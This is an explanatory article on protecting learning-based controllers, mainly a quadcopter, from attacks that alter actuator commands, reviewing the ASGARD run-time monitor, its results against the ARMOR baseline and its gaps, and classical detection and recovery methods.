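Their general test is whether the remaining actuators can cancel everything the lost one can do. In a linear model of a fighter jet, they could do so for any single actuator except the two that redirect the engine's exhaust. One of these affects yaw more than all the other actuators combined, and the other does the same for pitch. A machine that passes the test may still become slow. In a model of three heated offices, a takeover of the central heating and air conditioning made the rooms take up to 4.7 times as long to reach their target temperature.

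### A learned monitor for a drone

The drone that Salehi and Pattabiraman consider has no such spare command. Pitch moves it forwards and backwards, roll moves it sideways, and thrust moves it up and down, so none can replace another. Their system, ASGARD, published in September 2026, is instead designed to restore an altered command before the motors execute it.

ASGARD places a small neural network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. Training has two phases. In the first, a "teacher" version has information that no real drone would have: which command is under attack, how large the alteration is and how long it lasts. Each step works as follows:

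1. An encoder network compresses this information and the drone's position, orientation and velocities into 15 numbers.
2. The policy, which learns with PPO, reads the 15 numbers and issues a command. A further output predicts the state the drone should reach next if nobody interferes.
3. The simulated attacker may add a bias to the command.
4. The monitor receives the possibly altered command, the 15 numbers and the predicted state, and outputs a corrected command.
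5. The drone executes the corrected command, and the monitor learns to bring its output closer to the policy's original one.

Training mixes attacked and unattacked steps, so the monitor also has to learn when to leave a command alone.

The second phase trains a student version that can run on a real drone. The student encoder reads the last 80 steps of the flight, including the actions the drone executed, and learns to produce the same 15 numbers as the teacher. It can do this because an attack changes how the drone flies. For example, a drone that keeps drifting left after commands to fly straight probably has an altered roll command. A student monitor learns to match the teacher monitor's corrections, while the policy stays the same. In flight, the monitor processes every command, so ASGARD needs no separate step to detect attacks.

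### Results against altered commands

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested ASGARD on a simulated quadcopter flying to randomly chosen points. They compared it with a plain reinforcement learning controller and with the system in *ARMOR* (2025), which also uses a teacher and a student but sends the policy's commands straight to the motors. Each cell gives the percentage of missions completed, then the percentage that ended in a crash.

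| Altered command | Largest bias | Plain controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 18 / 69 | 25 / 57 | 95 / 0 |
| Roll | 1 | 19 / 80 | 23 / 75 | 94 / 0 |
| Thrust | 5 | 61 / 3 | 68 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| Gain | 15 | 64 / 35 | 85 / 14 | 94 / 0 |
| All four | 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 67 / 10 |

When the attacker altered one command, ASGARD completed 95 per cent of missions on average, compared with about 50 per cent for ARMOR and 40 per cent for the plain controller. ASGARD's advantage was largest for attacks on pitch and roll, which usually made the other two crash. When the attacker altered gain, ARMOR came within nine percentage points of ASGARD.

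Salehi and Pattabiraman call the attack on all four commands the worst case, but its biases are much smaller than those in most of the other attacks. ASGARD's 67 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle large biases on all four at once.

ASGARD also gave some protection against alterations it had not trained on. After training only on altered pitch, it completed 80 per cent of missions with altered roll, 60 per cent with altered thrust and 91 per cent with altered gain. After training only on altered gain, it completed 81 per cent with altered roll and 96 per cent with altered thrust, but 44 per cent with altered pitch. When the bias on roll grew gradually, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR completed none.

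The reported distances are hard to reconcile with these success rates. A mission counts as a success if the drone gets within 5 metres of its target. Under the thrust attack, 36 per cent of the plain controller's missions neither succeeded nor crashed, yet the drone's average distance from the target during the attack was only 0.6 metres.

### What the comparison leaves out

Salehi and Pattabiraman cite earlier work on action-adversarial training, including the papers by Tan and colleagues and by Tessler and colleagues, but did not include any controllers from that work in their comparison. They chose ARMOR because it had already outperformed adversarially trained controllers. But ARMOR was built for attacks on sensors, so that earlier result doesn't show whether ARMOR or adversarial training works better against altered commands.

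They adapted ARMOR to the new task by training it under action attacks and giving its teacher the same privileged information. This version is the closest in the comparison to a policy trained with altered actions. But the attacks were biases from set ranges, and no adversary searched for the most harmful ones. ARMOR's training was also still fluctuating heavily after ten million steps. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that a well-trained robust policy would fail too.

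The evaluation also lacks a much simpler defence that would be a useful baseline, which is to run an unmodified copy of the policy again just before the motors read the command. The monitor learns to reproduce the policy's original command, and the policy computes that command from the same 15 numbers that the monitor receives. In principle, the monitor could ignore the altered command and work out the original from those numbers. This is an inference from the published design, but it would help explain why ASGARD copes with unfamiliar alterations. The trained monitor can't be doing this perfectly, because altering all four commands does more harm than altering one.

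Little is known about the monitor's drawbacks. In training without attacks, ASGARD reached the same reward as the plain controller, so it doesn't appear to harm normal flight. Salehi and Pattabiraman describe the monitor as light enough for real-time use but give no timings, and they leave tests outside simulation to future work. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots run by large AI models, warns that run-time monitors can be too slow for fast control or stop a robot needlessly. It recommends reporting how much delay they add and how often they intervene, alongside the success rate.

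### An attacker who strikes later or knows the monitor

ASGARD's protection depends on where the attacker alters the command. An attacker can alter the policy's command because it passes through writable memory. The monitor's corrected command also changes at every step, so it has to pass through writable memory before the motors read it. An attacker who overwrites it there bypasses the monitor. Placing the monitor close to the motors shortens the time available for this attack but doesn't rule it out. The 15 numbers and the predicted state may be exposed in the same way.

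The altered command is one of the monitor's inputs, so an attacker who knows the monitor could also search for a value that makes it output something harmful, much as image attacks do with pictures. The gradual attacks in the tests followed fixed patterns and didn't exploit the monitor this way. A stronger test would train an adversary against the finished system, as Lee and colleagues did with their fine-tuned controllers.

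### Repairing the command or correcting the course

Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that controllers defended only in training have a basic weakness, because once deployed they pass every command to the motors and cannot intervene if someone has altered it. Such a controller cannot repair the altered command, but if its policy still reads the true state, it can correct the machine's course at the next step. If a bias stays constant or changes slowly, a policy with a memory of its recent commands could also estimate the bias from the drone's movement and subtract it in advance.

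Whether retraining or run-time repair works better depends on how large the alteration is. In the example machine, a trained policy can cope with pushes of 0.5 but not 0.9. A monitor that removed 80 per cent of each 0.9 push would leave 0.18, and the controller could then hold states up to 4.1. Salehi and Pattabiraman don't give the permitted range of each drone command, so it is unclear whether any policy could have corrected their larger biases.

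The two defences can also work together. A robust policy can handle any error the monitor does not correct and provide some protection if an attacker gets past the monitor.

Tan and colleagues doubted that learned controllers could recover once they left familiar trajectories. ASGARD only partly answers this doubt, because it mostly repairs the command before the drone goes off course.

### Detection and recovery in classical control

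Conventional control systems usually separate detecting an attack from recovering from it. A detector might compare sensors that should agree, or check measurements against the machine's known physics. Recovery then brings the machine to an acceptable state, such as parking a car on the hard shoulder.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, surveyed 30 papers on recovery published between 2014 and 2023. They distinguish "shallow" recovery, which keeps the normal controller and repairs the corrupted signal, from "deep" recovery, which switches to a controller built for recovery. ASGARD is a shallow method by this definition. Lu and colleagues consider deep methods more dependable because they are designed to steer the machine back to a safe state. Methods that use a known model of the machine can usually guarantee that it reaches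 that state, but methods that must learn its behaviour usually can't.

Few of the surveyed papers focus on attacks on actuators; most of those that name a target concern sensors or communication links. A later exception is *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025), which models a machine as a set of distinct states linked by events. After detecting an attack, its controller moves the machine to a region where the attacker can't interfere further, avoiding routes that would expose it to new attacks. The method assumes the controller can observe the attacks, which may not be true when software alters a command in memory.

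An attack must be detected while recovery is still possible, and a better policy can allow more time for this. Suppose an attacker applies pushes of 0.9 to the example machine, more than any policy can withstand, and the operator can cut off the attack after detecting it. The controller can still recover as long as x has not passed 5. Starting from 0, x passes 5 on the seventh step under the gentle policy that commands −0.3x, and on the fifteenth under the one that commands −1.2x. Training against an attack that will eventually succeed can therefore still be worthwhile, because it can more than double the time available for detection.

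Lu and colleagues also found that every paper they surveyed assumed that the recovery system was safe from attack. ASGARD makes the same assumption by placing its monitor in read-only memory. Neither approach protects a command that an attacker can still change after the last check.
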